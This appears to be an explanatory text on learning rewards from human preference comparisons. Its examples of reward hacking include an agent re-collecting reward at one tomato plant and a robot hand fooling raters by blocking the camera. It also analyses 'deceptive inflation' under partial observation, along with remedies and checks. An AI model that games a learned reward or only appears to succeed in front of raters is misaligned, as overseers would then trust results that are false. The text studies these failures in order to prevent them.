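A small error in the reward matters more after training, because training steers the policy towards whatever the reward overvalues. Tien and colleagues measured this with noisy simulated raters. The rewards learned from these raters were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect raters on the states in the training comparisons, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

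*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes an agent that should water every tomato plant on a small grid. A standard method was trained on 1,800 comparisons, including many in which the run that visited more plants was preferred. It learned to reward every entry into a square with a plant, although only the first visit waters the plant. The agent then stayed at a single plant and collected the reward repeatedly.

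The typical sign that an agent is exploiting the learned reward is that its learned return keeps rising while its runs look worse, so somebody has to watch runs during training. Automatic safeguards are hard to build. When Tien and colleagues penalized the agent for leaving the region covered by the training comparisons, performance got even worse because the agent exploited the penalty too.

Collecting new comparisons throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, is the more dependable remedy. If raters see the agent staying at one plant and prefer a run that waters three, the next learned reward function will assign less reward to staying.

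### What the rater can't see

Fresh comparisons don't help if the bad run also looks good to the rater. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, shows a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the camera and the ball, so it only seemed to grasp it. The raters approved. The team added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

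*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of a run. In its model, the rater forms a belief about what happened out of sight and compares the returns expected under that belief. The program treats each comparison as if the rater had seen everything.

Suppose a shelf hides part of the robot's floor from the camera. A route behind the shelf reaches the goal in 8 steps but crosses a hazard, while an open route takes 18 steps and is safe. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −0.1 per step and −2 per hazard, so the hidden route returns 7.2 and the open one 8.2. A rater who can't see behind the shelf and estimates a 25 percent chance of a hazard there expects the hidden route to return 10 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 8.7. The rater therefore tends to prefer the hidden route, and training on such choices teaches the robot to take it.

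Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The rater overestimates the trained policy's runs more than the best policy's, so the trained policy looks better. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose the hidden route is safe and returns 9.2, but the rater puts the chance of a hazard at 75 percent and expects only 7.7. The robot then learns to take the open route, which is ten steps longer, because the rater can see that it is safe. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the policy gives up real return to stop the rater from underestimating it.

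They prove that a policy that appears best but isn't must show at least one of these two failures when measured against a policy that is best but doesn't appear so. The proof assumes that each state looks the same to the rater every time it occurs, and the result holds even if the rater makes unlimited comparisons.

A program that knew exactly what the rater believed could correct for some of this. But the rater's choices may reveal only an average over runs that look alike to the rater. In the first example, they show that 0.75 times the return of a safe hidden run plus 0.25 times the return of a hazardous one is 8.7. Returns of 9.2 and 7.2 fit, but so do 8.2 and 10.2, which would reward the robot for driving into the hazard. Comparisons involving visible hazards would determine which pair is correct, provided the reward model treats all hazards alike.

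In four small tests, a program given the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory did not determine the answer in that case. Nobody knows real raters' beliefs that precisely, so it is more practical to show raters more of what happens, with a second camera or an on-screen hazard counter. If raters judge a sample of old pairs again with this fuller view and their verdicts change, the old labels are unreliable.

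The reward model can also fail because its inputs leave out relevant information. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from its inputs, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

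### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Raters who see everything still make mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with simulated raters that depart from perfect answers in five ways:

- A random rater chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so errors are common when two clips have similar totals.
- A mistaken rater gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however clear the pair.
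- A short-sighted rater multiplies rewards by 0.9 for every step before the end of the clip. A hazard 15 steps before the end then counts about a fifth as much as one on the last step.
- A skipping rater gives no answer when both clips have a total below some threshold.
- A rater who allows ties calls two clips equal when their totals are close.

In tests on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE and a version of the 2017 method both did fairly well when every answer was correct, even if raters skipped some pairs or called them ties. Both often did poorly when raters answered randomly or made mistakes. On the harder walking task, allowing skips and ties gave better results than forcing a choice on every pair.

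Tien and colleagues found the opposite for skips. The rewards learned from their skipping rater had test accuracy at least as high as those learned from a perfect rater, but led to far worse policies. Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Lee and colleagues collected theirs during training. Without comparisons between bad runs, a program may never learn which failures are worse, and with a fixed set, no later comparisons can correct this.

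Filters for wrong labels mostly assume that errors are random. One such filter, RIME, flags any label that strongly contradicts the current reward model. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, a wrong label has a loss of 4.6 and stands out, but at a probability of 0.55 the loss is only 0.8 and the label passes.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with labeling errors concentrated on certain kinds of pairs. The table gives the average final return over five runs for a simulated running robot, by the share of wrong labels.

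| Which labels are wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs of similar runs | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores almost equally | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| A mix of the last two criteria | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Across three tasks, 83 percent of the concentrated error patterns did more damage than random errors when 10 percent of labels were wrong. Many of these differences are smaller than the spread between runs. On a two-legged walking task, the errors in the third row did less damage than random ones at most error rates.

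Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME did not come first in 94 percent of the tests on the running robot, 63 percent on the two-legged walker and 56 percent on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75 percent of the time, so only the running task gives a clear reason to avoid the filter.

A vision-language model's errors did less harm than random errors at the same rate. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model that Li and colleagues tried misjudged 46 percent of pairs, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong answer makes little difference to the reward. Such errors would matter more for the step limit, because arrivals at steps 29 and 30 look almost the same but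 belong in different tiers.

### Raters with different standards

Raters can also disagree when each of them is consistent. If 60 of 100 raters always pick the safe run and 40 always pick the fast one, fitting a single Bradley–Terry reward to their choices gives a slight preference for safety, although none of them thinks the choice is close.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward with four, called experts. Another part of the network uses the whole clip to set each expert's weight, and the reward for each step is the weighted average. An extra term in the loss keeps the network from relying on one expert for everything.

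The comparisons came from 100 crowdsourced raters and covered six walking, running and hopping tasks. The average score was 84.3 with four experts, 77.4 with one, and 67.3 with a version of RIME adapted to fixed data. In a separate test on the same tasks, with an extra 30 percent of the labels flipped, the four experts kept 88 percent of their score and the single expert kept 74 percent. On five robot-arm tasks, with labels from ten raters, the averages were almost equal (74.6 and 73.4), and the single expert was better at opening a door.

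Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to variety among the raters. The difference between four experts and one was negligible with ten raters and grew as they drew the same number of labels from more people, which supports this explanation. But the weights depend only on the clip, not on who rated it, so two raters who disagree about the same pair still get a single prediction between their answers. The experts can represent a crowd that applies different standards to different clips, but not two camps with opposite views of the same clip.

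To find groups of raters with different standards, the designer has to record who gave each label and show some pairs to several people and others to the same person twice. If a rater makes independent errors at rate ε, two answers to the same pair will differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε), or 18 percent if ε is 10 percent. If different raters disagree much more often than single raters contradict themselves, they probably have different standards. The designer then has to make the instruction clearer or choose between the standards, because collecting more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the split.

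### Repairing a hand-written reward

A designer often has a reward that is mostly right. Preference-based reward repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps that reward and learns only a correction g for each transition:

```
repaired reward = hand-written reward + g
```

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as an earlier controller. These comparisons expose whatever the new policy is exploiting. The program then fits g with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and two penalties. The first keeps g near zero on pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The second keeps g near zero on the preferred run in pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly, so the program corrects the ranking mostly by lowering the reward of the worse run.

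On the larger floor from the discussion of safety, the hand-written score was 7.1 for a safe 29-step run and 7.5 for a 5-step run through a hazard. If a rater prefers the safe run, the scores are in the wrong order. Raising the rewards along the safe route would fix the order but could also lead the robot to visit those squares just to collect the rewards. Taking 2 points off the hazardous run fixes the order without that side effect.

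The tests used four tasks with known flaws in their hand-written rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Counts all plants as watered while the agent is at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Merging traffic | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Neglects the patient's health | 1,521 |
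| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out political cost | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |

After two rounds, repair did better than every alternative on three of the tasks, and on traffic it matched learning a reward from scratch. The two rounds together used 722 comparisons for tomatoes, 722 for traffic, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. These comparisons covered far fewer runs, because the program paired every run of one policy with every run of the other. For tomatoes and traffic, the 361 comparisons in each round covered only 38 runs.

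Simulated raters with access to the true reward gave all of these labels, and in every task except insulin they judged complete runs of 100 to 300 steps. At ten seconds per answer, one round of the pandemic task would take a person about 17 hours, and a person would need longer than that to judge months of public policy. In the tomato task, performance fell when the simulated raters were twice as noisy.

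The method needs a reasonable reward to start from. It still worked when the starting reward undervalued good behaviour and when the reference policy was random, but it failed in the tomato task when the starting reward was random. The repaired rewards for traffic and the pandemic still worked when new policies trained on them for longer than in the original rounds. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made the policy worse, so a reward that has passed a check may need to be checked again if it is used for longer training.

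Repair can also stop too early. Once the new policy's runs are preferred to the reference policy's and the reward also ranks them higher, the comparisons give no reason to change anything, even if a better policy exists. The correction for the step limit also needs the step count as an input.

### Checking the robot with the step limit

The designer can first check the learned reward, before training a policy on it. The instruction determines which run is better in many pairs, so a script can build the runs and compare their scores without raters. The table shows the results for a plausible but faulty reward that gives 10 for the goal and 5 for the subgoal, and subtracts 0.1 per step and 2 per hazard. Each pair lists the better run first, and the last three pairs come from floors with hazards.

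| Pair | Scores | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal at step 29, goal at step 30 | 7.1, 7.0 | yes |
| Subgoal at step 19, subgoal at step 20 | 3.1, 3.0 | yes |
| Goal at step 29, subgoal at step 10 | 7.1, 4.0 | yes |
| Subgoal at step 19, goal at step 30 | 3.1, 7.0 | no |
| Safe goal in 28 steps, goal in 18 through a hazard | 7.2, 6.2 | yes |
| Safe goal in 29 steps, goal in 5 through a hazard | 7.1, 7.5 | no |
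| Safe goal in 18 steps, goal in 28 through a hazard | 8.2, 5.2 | yes |

Any reward with a step penalty passes the first pair, so that pair alone can't show whether the reward enforces the 30-step limit. To check this, the designer also needs to score an arrival at step 28. With this reward, the score drops by 0.1 from step 28 to 29 and by 0.1 again from 29 to 30, so the reward contains no deadline. The fourth pair exposes the same fault directly, because the late run to the goal must score lower than reaching the subgoal.

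The pairs of safe, slow runs and unsafe, fast ones should include the largest time difference that can occur. Here only the pair with a 24-step difference reveals that the hazard penalty is too small. The last pair swaps the speeds, so the safe run is fast and the unsafe one is slow, like the swapped colours of Hwang and colleagues. A learned reward that favoured slow runs would pass the two pairs above it and fail this one. These tests can prove that a reward is wrong, but a perfect result covers only the faults somebody thought of. It also doesn't show how much risk the robot will accept when its wheels can slip.

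The next check is to do new runs of the fully trained policy while the simulator counts steps and hazards. Some runs should start with a delay long enough that the agent can reach only the subgoal in time. People should also watch some of the runs, because the counters record only what the designer chose to count.

When a run fails, the designer can use the learned reward to score both the failed run and a scripted run that does the task properly. If the failed run scores higher, as it did in all three of Tien and colleagues' tasks, the reward is wrong. If the scripted run scores higher, the reward ranks these two runs correctly, and policy training is the first thing to check.

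Fresh runs reveal exploitation that no prepared pair would catch, but they can miss rare events. If 100 runs contain no hazard, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the hazard rate is still almost 3 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a hazard. The result applies only to this policy on these floors, so a new layout or further training requires new runs.

Finally, a second group of raters who supplied no training labels can compare the policy's runs with the scripted ones, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the scripted runs, the first group may have misread the instruction or applied a standard that others don't share. Repeated pairs help to distinguish these problems from carelessness.

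Agreement between the two groups of raters means little if both see the same view, because a second group would have approved of the simulated hand just as readily as the first. The new raters should therefore also get a second camera angle, the step count and the hazard log. Even then, they can't decide between two trajectories if the instruction doesn't establish which is better, for example when one arrives on time but unsafely and the other arrives safely but late.
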